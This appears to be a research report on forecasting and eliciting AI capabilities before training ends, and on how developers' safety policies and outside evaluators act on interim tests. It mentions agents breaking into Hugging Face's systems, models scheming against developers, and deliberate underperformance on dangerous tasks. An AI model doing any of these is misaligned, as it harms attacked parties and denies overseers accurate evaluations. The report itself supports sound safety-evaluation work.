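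A number $H$ measures the amount of help, and $H = 0$ is the original test. Scores rose smoothly with $H$, including for models that scored almost nothing without hints. More help had much the same effect as a larger model, so the researchers fitted one formula to both:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(F,\; l + \frac{u-l}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

$C$ is the computation used in training or, for some families, the number of weights. $F$ is the weakest models' score, $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve, and the three $\beta$s set its position and slope. If $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 8$, for example, showing a model a quarter more of the solution has the same effect as using ten times the computation. Weak models given plenty of help therefore reveal the part of the curve that stronger models will reach without help. Setting $H$ to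 zero and $C$ to the planned model's value gives the forecast.

The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{23}$ operations. The largest solved 25.9 per cent of GSM8K, while every model below $10^{22}$ operations scored 2 per cent or less. With logit mixing, the researchers forecast the largest model's score to within three points using only models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's total. A standard curve fitted to the unhinted scores gave a forecast that was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when models up to $10^{22}$ operations were included.

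Van Adrichem and colleagues also reduced forecast error by averaging over seeds. When they averaged three models at each level of computation below the largest, the mean error over nine forecasts from different parts of the ladder was 3.3 points. With a single model per level, it was 10.2 points.

A simpler version, which needs no stronger model, averages the forecasts from truncation and masking. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, its median error was 4.3 points, against 21 for the standard curve. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5 on AIME, where the standard curve used the two smallest models and predicted nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. On Delphi, however, truncation and masking each had large errors when forecasting over long distances. The average did well because these errors were in opposite directions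 and partly cancelled, but they may cancel less well in another family.

Logit mixing requires a stronger model with the same tokenizer, and the forecasts also depend on that model's style. When the researchers chose a stronger model from the same family as the models they were testing, it wrote unnatural solutions that referred to "the hint", and the forecasts were poor. The large models' true scores were also available throughout, so these forecasts were all less demanding than forecasts made before the results existed.

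The factor of 1,000 compares finished models on a ladder and does not transfer directly to a partial run. To use hints during training, a developer could test several checkpoints at each level of help and fit the same formula, with the number of tokens in place of $C$. The forecast would extrapolate by far less than a factor of 1,000, which should make it easier. But a change in the training data or the learning rate could still break the trend, as it can for any forecast from a single run.

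For long tasks that use tools, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, replaying part of a successful attempt and leaving the model to finish it. This would be useful for the dangerous skills that evaluators care about most, since a model could manage the last few steps of breaking into a network while still failing every complete attempt. The method requires a successful attempt to replay, just as fine-tuning requires examples of the task. With either method, evaluators can anticipate only abilities they have already thought to look for.

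## How much ability appears only after pretraining?

A base model can fail every task in a benchmark that its post-trained version mostly passes. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in software projects by reading files, editing them and running commands. Five of the six fixed none, but the released versions of those five, after post-training, score between 38.8 and 80.6 per cent. The base models' scores did not indicate which would become the strongest.

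Post-training may have taught these models to repair software, or to use abilities they already had. If they already had the abilities, a score of zero at the end of pretraining means the test failed to detect them.

### Why a base model fails at what it has nearly learned

If an evaluator types "Name the river that flows through Vienna", a base model may add a second quiz question instead of answering, because web pages often list questions one after another. The model may also give the right answer in a form the scoring program rejects, such as a sentence instead of a letter.

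Hard mathematics needs pages of working, and a base model that has read mostly finished solutions may answer too soon. In *Every Activation Boosted*, the Ling Team shows how much this can matter by comparing two versions of each base model, one of which had extra examples of long worked reasoning in its mid-training text. The table gives the percentage scores for both versions of the smallest model, which has 16 billion weights.

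| Benchmark | Without the extra reasoning text | With it |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 2.1 | 43.8 |
| MATH | 62.0 | 82.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 13.7 | 34.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| MMLU | 74.2 | 74.3 |

Scores rose steeply on multi-step problems but hardly rose on others. Someone who tested only the first version on AIME would have thought the model was very bad at competition mathematics.

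Tools add another obstacle. A harness, the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results, can read only commands in an exact format. When Yu and colleagues gave one base model a heading that normally comes before a command, it wrote ordinary prose instead 48 per cent of the time. In more than half of those cases, it also made up the tool's reply or the user's next message. It was continuing a transcript of somebody using tools, as pretraining had taught it to do.

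The researchers got more usable commands from the model without changing its weights. In a small trial, typing the first characters of each command for the model raised the share of usable commands from 27 to 50 per cent. In another trial, doubling the length limit on each output from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised the share from 68 to 80 per cent, because the shorter limit had cut off nearly every command.

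Only one of the six base models, Qwen 3.5 35B, repaired any bugs unaided. It solved 20.2 per cent of the tasks, but ranked only fourth after post-training. Yu and colleagues think it was probably more familiar with transcripts of tool use rather than better at programming.

### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can already do. The boundary between eliciting an ability and creating one is blurred, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. In that trivial sense, even a random network "contains" a correct proof. A more useful approach is to count how often the base model succeeds when it makes many attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

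$$\text{pass@}K = 1-(1-p)^K$$

The way reinforcement learning works gives some reason to think that it mainly strengthens what is already there. In a common method, which the Ling Team also uses, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training program compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation of }R}$$

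Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards are equal, every $A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before training can make it do so more often.

Qi and colleagues found this kind of strengthening in EvoLM. They trained a model with one billion weights by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mathematics problems, with up to 32 passes through the set. Its accuracy with one answer per problem levelled off after 8 to 16 passes. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) started to fall after only four passes. Among those solved problems, the share of correct attempts kept rising. The model became more reliable on some problems but stopped solving others that it had solved only occasionally.

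Yu and colleagues cite two studies with similar findings. Yang Yue's group concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model can already produce. Fang Wu's group found that, with many attempts per problem, trained models lost more correct solutions than they gained.

However, other EvoLM results seem to point the other way. Pass@16 in mathematics was higher after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone in all five combinations of model size and pretraining length for which Qi and colleagues list results. For their largest model with the most pretraining, it rose from 47.6 to 58.4 per cent.

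This does not prove that the model gained new abilities, because 16 attempts are too few to reliably detect a weak one. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, it has only a 15 per cent chance of solving it within 16. If training raises its success rate to one in five, that chance becomes 97 per cent. The model would usually seem to have learned to solve the problem during training, although it could already solve it occasionally.

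Allowing more attempts creates the opposite risk. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63 per cent chance of producing the right one within 1,000 attempts. A base model that catches up with its trained successor at $K = 1{,}000$ may not have solved the problem. To find out, evaluators have to check the working or use tasks that a model can't pass by guessing.

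The argument that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities is weakest for long tasks. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It would complete the whole task about once in a billion attempts. If post-training raises its reliability to 98 per cent per step, it would complete the task about 55 per cent of the time. The base model could already do every step, yet no practical number of attempts at the whole task would have shown that it could learn to complete it. Reinforcement learning would need to start with shorter tasks or demonstrations, because nearly all of the model's attempts at the whole task would fail.

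Once a model has mastered easier problems, it may also occasionally solve harder ones and learn from those successes. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman chess from random play, so reinforcement learning can in principle create skill. But AlphaZero played against itself, so it always had an opponent it could sometimes beat. A language model given a set of very hard problems may never solve any of them.

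There is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities in short runs on questions with a single answer, but this evidence does not establish a general limit on what post-training can add. EvoLM's models had at most four billion weights, and Qi and colleagues used only one reinforcement-learning method. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, which had a similar pretraining loss, also suggests that longer and more varied post-training can add a great deal, whether we call the gain elicitation or learning.

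### How the amount of pretraining affects the result

Qi and colleagues also gave models with different amounts of pretraining the same later training: 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining, mostly on mathematics, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every pretraining run had a complete learning-rate schedule. The table shows percentage accuracy in mathematics, with one answer per problem.

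| Weights | Pretraining tokens | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8 | 17.5 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1 | 20.1 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0 | 27.8 |

The smaller model gained little from quadrupling its pretraining, and some of its scores on tasks outside mathematics fell after 160 billion tokens. The larger model was slightly behind the smaller one at 80 billion tokens, but another 80 billion nearly doubled its score. An evaluator who post-trained the larger model at 80 billion tokens would have learned what it could do at that stage, but would have badly underestimated the gain from further pretraining.

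Continued pretraining on mathematical text helped the smaller model even more. Without it, the model scored 6.0 per cent on a corrected version of GSM8K after 160 billion tokens of pretraining and the same fine-tuning. Adding 50 billion tokens of mathematics before fine-tuning raised the score to 19.3 per cent. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text, to reduce forgetting, raised it further to 21.0 per cent.

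Without continued pretraining on mathematics, reinforcement learning left the model worse on several measures than fine-tuning alone did. Reinforcement learning helped more when the model had first trained on more mathematics. Post-training a checkpoint before mid-training can therefore understate what the same post-training would achieve afterwards.

The Ling Team gave the same fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to two versions of its smallest model, one of which had been trained on extra reasoning text. That version was still ahead on AIME after 450 steps of reinforcement learning. If it had learned only a format from the extra text, the other version should have learned the format in post-training and caught up. The version with the extra text may have learned something deeper, although a longer run might have closed the gap.

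### Predicting a coding agent from its base model

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by letting a stronger model do the part that a base model can't yet do. Yu and colleagues apply this idea, which resembles the hints of van Adrichem and colleagues, to software repair. They collect successful attempts by strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then replay each one and run the project's tests after changes to the code. The first step at which the tests pass is the decisive step. They give the base model everything that happened before it, and use three methods to see how the model handles what comes next:

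- They measure how much probability the base model gives to the strong model's action, in bits per byte. They leave out the characters that only format the command.
- They show it that action alongside three that fail the tests, and ask it to choose.
- They let it take over for up to three steps, and count the task as solved if any of $K$ attempts passes the tests.

They tried these methods on ten base models from several developers and compared the resulting rankings with those of the released, post-trained models. The figures in the table are Spearman correlations. The transcripts for the first three rows came from DeepSWE, a separate set of programming tasks. The last three rows are ordinary programming benchmarks. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work.

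| Test of the base model | With SWE-bench Verified | With Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte at the decisive step | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Choosing between actions | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Taking over, 32 attempts | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a project) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −0.39 | −0.57 |

A developer choosing between these ten models by HumanEval score would have done worse than by choosing at random. It also matters that bits per byte is measured at the decisive step. When Yu and colleagues measured it over every step, its correlation with SWE-bench Verified fell to 0.92, because many steps are routine.

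The method makes mistakes when models are close. The takeover test ranked Kimi K2 below two models that it beat by only 0.6 and 2.1 points after post-training. Kimi K2 also ranks fourth of the ten on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, so no single ranking of the base models could have predicted both results. The choice of transcripts matters too. With transcripts from a third benchmark, SWE-Pro, the correlation for choosing between actions was only 0.61.

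High correlations are also easier to get with these ten models because their scores after post-training range from 38.8 to 80.6 per cent, so even a rough test can put many pairs in the right order. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 multiple-choice questions in APTBench, an earlier test of base models' potential as agents, and judged 43 per cent invalid, for example because the answer marked correct was wrong. The average score on APTBench's software section still correlated at 0.88 with scores on SWE-bench Verified.

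The correlations predict only how models will rank, not how many bugs each will repair. All ten models were finished base models, so the results don't show whether the method can distinguish two checkpoints taken a week apart in the same run. The method also mostly tests whether a model can finish a repair after a stronger model has investigated the bug, so a model might do well on that last step and still be unable to find the faulty file.

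### Giving a checkpoint a short round of post-training

A more direct solution is to post-train a copy of the checkpoint briefly, then test it. Yu and colleagues gave three of their base models the same 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (16.8 billion tokens). The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved.

| Model | Base model | After short fine-tuning | Released version |
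|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.0 | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.0 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.2 | 61.2 | 69.2 |

After the short fine-tuning, the models ranked in the right order and reached between 73 and 88 per cent of the released versions' scores. These results are much more informative than two scores of 0 and one of 20.

The extra training itself takes little computation. For a model the size of the largest K2-Horizon, 16.8 billion tokens is about 0.1 per cent of pretraining. Preparing the checkpoint can take far more. Fine-tuning may work less well on a checkpoint still at a high learning rate, and annealing it first, with a branch of the length discussed earlier, would take about 90 times as many tokens. The developer also needs good examples of the task, staff to run the training and time to test the result. Reinforcement learning adds to the computation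 because the model has to generate many attempts to learn from.

Apart from sampling error, the score is a lower bound on what post-training could get from that checkpoint. Nemotron 3 Super's 53.1 per cent shows that developers can bring its base model to at least about that level. The released version scored higher, and a better training recipe might go further still.

A poor post-training recipe can hide much of a checkpoint's ability. When Qi and colleagues used 350,000 or more problems for reinforcement learning, their model's scores dropped sharply because its answers became too long for the space available. In another experiment, they repeated the same fine-tuning examples, and performance outside mathematics peaked after two to four passes and then declined. An evaluator who used too many problems or passes could easily have blamed the low scores on the checkpoint.

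The bound applies to the checkpoint plus the extra training, so it does not show that the ability was already in the weights. The same is true of the results from Snell and colleagues' fine-tuned models. This is not a serious drawback for an evaluator worried about theft of the weights, since a thief could also fine-tune the model. But if the evaluator wants to know what the checkpoint can do unaided, the training examples should not be too similar to the test.

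### The same weights in a different harness

Even for a finished model, a score depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which continues Chollet's work on grid puzzles. It puts a model in unfamiliar games whose rules it must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, called the Provider Adapter.

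A game takes many separate requests to the model, and the difference lies in what the model keeps between them. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management system, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window. The model can then build on its earlier reasoning about a game instead of relying on its notes.

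The Provider Adapter run scored higher than the standard one despite costing less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's low scores puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings were retaining reasoning and condensing conversations. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

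Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they suit different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers under the same conditions. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 on that harness. The higher score is the relevant one for ruling out an ability, because people who use or misuse a model can choose whatever software works best.

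A half-trained checkpoint would probably not gain 37 points from the same change, since it has not yet learned to reason at length or play through a harness. But it is more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the task, and some of those failures are hard to spot. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, an overloaded server returned empty responses, which the scoring software counted as ordinary failed attempts. The model scored zero, then 34.7 per cent when they reran the test without the overload.

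An evaluator should check that a test can detect an ability before concluding that a checkpoint lacks it. One way is to run a model known to have the ability through the same harness, with the same limits on length and number of attempts. If that model also fails, the checkpoint's score of zero doesn't show whether it has the ability. If the known model passes, the evaluator can give the checkpoint progressively more help, such as better prompts, more attempts and a short round of fine-tuning. If the checkpoint's score is still rising at the end, the evaluator has not yet found its limit.

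## How do developers and outside evaluators use assessments made before training ends?

Before anyone has found the limit of what a model can do, its developers have to decide whether to keep training it, whether to let their own staff use it, and whether to release it. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety policies that tie these decisions to test results.

### From a score to a decision

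A policy needs four parts to turn an interim result into a decision. A trigger determines when the developer tests the model. A threshold describes the ability that would call for stronger precautions. A margin allows for what the test missed and for what the model will learn before the next test. If the result plus the margin reaches the threshold, the developer takes an action, such as a fuller assessment, better safeguards or a pause.

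Suppose a developer decides that it needs stronger safeguards for any model that, once finished, could complete half of a set of 200 network-intrusion tasks. It briefly fine-tunes a checkpoint, tests it, and has to choose the score at which it will act.

The result is only a lower bound on what fuller post-training would bring out. If short fine-tuning brought out about 80 per cent of the finished version's score in earlier models, a finished score of 50 corresponds to 40 on the interim test. Scores in earlier runs also rose by up to 14 points between one scheduled test and the next, which brings the figure down to 26. And with 200 tasks and a score near 20 per cent, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the developer subtracts another 6 to allow for bad luck:

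$$50 \times 0.8 - 14 - 6 = 20$$

The developer should therefore act at 20 per cent. Many checkpoints that score 22 per cent will never become dangerous, and acting on them will waste time. Testing twice as often would reduce these false alarms, because if the gain between tests were only 7 points, the developer could wait until a checkpoint scored 27 per cent.

The 14 points are the least reliable number in the calculation because they come from past runs. The largest K2-Horizon model's score on GPQA Diamond barely changed in the third stage of mid-training and then rose sharply in the fourth, so a margin based on the third stage would have been much too small.

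The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required a margin equal to a sixfold increase in computation. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that margin. The company had no techniques that could confidently predict the margin, so it relied on rough predictions and what it had observed. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

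### What sets off a test

The early policies timed tests by growth in "effective computation", the computation used in training, adjusted upwards when better methods get more out of the same machines. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase, including during a training run, and at least every three months. It set a sixfold margin before the threshold, larger than the fourfold interval, so that a model that only just passed one test would be tested again before it could reach the threshold.

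OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for a test after every twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

These multiples lead to different schedules. If a training run ends with 16 times the effective computation of the last model tested, the fourfold rule calls for tests a quarter of the way through and at the end. The twofold rule adds tests at an eighth and at half. The sixfold rule calls for only one test, three eighths of the way through.

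Computation is a poor guide to gains late in training, however. K2-Horizon's GPQA score jumped with about 1 per cent of its training text, and a rule that requires tests at set multiples of computation would not have required one between those two stages. The calendar rules were meant to catch such gains.

More recent policies rely less on computation:

| Developer | Earlier interval | More recent triggers |
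|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold growth or three months (2023) | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Twofold growth (2023) | New frontier models and some internal agents (April 2025), and a safety review before each next stage (November 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold growth or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular early-warning tests, with alert levels set below the thresholds (September 2025) |

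Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, requires an extra analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. It also requires one within 30 days of the company determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. These risks are automated research and harmful behaviour by the model in high-stakes settings. Neither requirement covers a checkpoint that has not been put to use, however capable it is.

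OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers each new frontier model intended for release, and agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially extend what its systems can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Under this arrangement, OpenAI must test a model before employees start using it for practical work. The arrangement does not set how often OpenAI tests a model during the research stage, which can include months of training.

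Thresholds have also become harder to turn into a score. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. One criterion for AI research is that AI contributions plausibly double the rate of progress. If capabilities had been growing as if effective computation rose ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold rise. No test of a checkpoint measures this doubling directly. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

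People also decide what action to take at the end of the process. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but the board and an independent trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' models.

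GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a delay in narrower circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It remains free to pause at other times. The same alarming result on an interim test can therefore lead to different obligations under the two policies.

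### What the European code asks for during development

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate governance framework how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

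The code asks developers to define trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life, including development, and to justify their choice. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or a change in who has access. The tests may be automated and do not have to meet the standards for a full evaluation. If the results suggest that the risk has changed materially, the developer has to look more closely.

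Developers who sign the code also agree to leave a margin that accounts for improvements in capability after the assessment, weak elicitation and the record of similar assessments. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. The code does not specify the size of the margin or the interval between the lighter tests, so two developers could comply with very different schedules.

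For full evaluations, the blogger miclchen quotes its more specific guidance in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which is that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. That is about 28 calendar days, longer than some stages of training. Post-training took nine days for the largest Olmo 3 model, so a full evaluation of its last base checkpoint, started at the same time, could have finished almost three weeks after the post-trained model was ready.

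### Astra: acting on preliminary evidence

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. An interim assessment of whether a model has reached the Critical level can therefore affect the training run.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model later sold as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The company nevertheless applied its strictest security requirements to work on Astra and kept a significant number of training and evaluation jobs paused until they met those requirements.

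On 1 September, after more evaluations, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* mentions a second ability in the criteria, planning and carrying out a detailed new attack strategy with little or no human involvement.

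The August evidence was enough for precautions even though it was not enough for the September conclusion. If $p$ is the probability that the model is over the threshold, $H$ is the harm from carrying on without precautions when it is, and $D$ is the cost of taking them, precautions are worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{D}{H}$$

If the possible harm is 50 times as large as the harm from delay, a developer should delay whenever the probability is above 2 per cent. A developer who "cannot rule out" the harm might mean a probability of 5 per cent or 90 per cent, and should delay in either case. The exact probability matters more for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

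It is less clear how good the tests were. OpenAI's August post gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how near the threshold the first results were. If the later evaluations used a later checkpoint, the model may have improved in the meantime. A single confirmed warning is also little evidence of how often such warnings are false. To judge that, outsiders would need a list of all the preliminary warnings, including those that further testing ruled out.

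The Astra result was only partly responsible for the slowdown that summer. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, citing both the Astra evidence and the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that attack.

### Mythos Preview: three successes against six

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, assessed two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from public release in 2026. The first checkpoint completed an attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later one did so in 6 of 10.

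It is tempting to say that the model became twice as good. But ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates:

| Checkpoint | Successes | Observed rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Later | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The ranges overlap heavily. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often chance would split the results at least this unevenly if the checkpoints were equally capable. If we divide the 20 attempts, 9 of them successful, at random into two groups of ten, one group has three or fewer successes 37 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 12 points in favour of the first checkpoint to 60 points in favour of the later one.

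The later checkpoint may well be better, since models usually improve with training, but these attempts add little evidence that it is. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, the Institute would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Long attacks on simulated networks take a lot of computation, so 80 attempts in total would be a substantial request.

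For many safety decisions, the difference between the checkpoints hardly matters, because the first result had already shown that the model could complete the attack. If its true success rate had been only 1 per cent, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts would have been about 1 in 9,000. A policy of acting once a model can complete this attack at all would have required action at the first checkpoint.

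Ten failures would have been much less informative. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time still has a 6 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, and an attacker using it could keep trying until an attempt worked. Small tests are therefore better at showing that a checkpoint has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. Both results also come from a single simulated network, so they do not establish how often either checkpoint would succeed against other networks.

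### Is a nearly finished checkpoint close enough?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety tests on its new models. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of the report, says GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had only days. One complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints while still developing the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public would get a version that had not gone through the same tests.

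OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that automation had made the tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In a survey response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final release candidates.

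The complaint is much weaker in o3's case if assessors had the final candidates long enough to repeat the important tests. With only a day or two, they would have had to rely mainly on the earlier results.

"Nearly identical" is ambiguous because two checkpoints can be close in training time but differ in ability, as K2-Horizon's did when the data changed. If a developer is only adjusting tone or correcting a few faults in the last days of post-training, the earlier results probably still apply. But teaching the model to use tools more reliably during that time could make an attack that nearly worked succeed.

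A developer can check whether an earlier version's results still apply to the final version by running a quick set of tests on both and publishing how many answers changed. If none of 300 randomly chosen tasks changes from failure to success, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of similar tasks would. The tasks need to be close to the limit of the model's ability, because tasks that both versions always pass or always fail would show no change even if the final version were considerably stronger.

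The same report raised a separate problem with elicitation. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for dangerous tasks to see what a determined misuser could get from them, but the Financial Times found that it had done so only with older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Testing the exact model released to the public would not fix this, because a test without fine-tuning can understate the capabilities of a finished model as well as those of a checkpoint.

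### Giving outsiders the checkpoints

Outside evaluators can test a checkpoint only if the developer gives them access, and they rarely get much time with it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators sometimes get longer. miclchen reports that METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release and spent three of those weeks actively testing it.

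Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that outside assessors need access to more than the final checkpoint, even if they have plenty of time to test it. It wants them to examine all of post-training, including intermediate checkpoints, the tasks the model attempted and how the developer responded to warning signs. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

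Intermediate checkpoints would also be useful for assessing capability. With several of them, an evaluator could measure how quickly an ability was growing and base the margin on that run instead of on past ones. They could also help expose a model that deliberately underperforms. If a late checkpoint did worse than an early one only on dangerous tasks, an evaluator would have reason to investigate.

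On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to what each evaluation needs. The individual agreements, which Mowshowitz describes in detail, vary considerably:

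| Assessor | Access | Main question | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Relevant checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's own tests miss? | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints, for four months | Could models covertly work against their developers? | OpenAI chooses the staff and may request redactions |
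| Transluce | Selected released and unreleased models, for six weeks | How good are OpenAI's post-training alignment tests? | No publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | What is going wrong in a run, and why? | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The agreements mention training checkpoints explicitly only for METR and Apollo Research. All four assignments are mainly about how models behave, and none is a general assessment of dangerous capabilities. METR may conduct elicitation experiments within its chosen run, and these could reveal abilities that OpenAI had missed, but that is not the purpose of the work.

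Critics compared the terms with a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

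OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research may state publicly how redactions affect its conclusions.

The most important limit for assessing capability is that the developer selects the checkpoints. Scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, so a few chosen by the developer can suggest a steeper or flatter trend than the full series would, even if the developer doesn't intend to mislead. An assessor could avoid this by choosing checkpoints at random from a complete list that gives the number of tokens or training steps for each. The assessor would also need permission to fine-tune them.

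### Waiting before the company uses its own model

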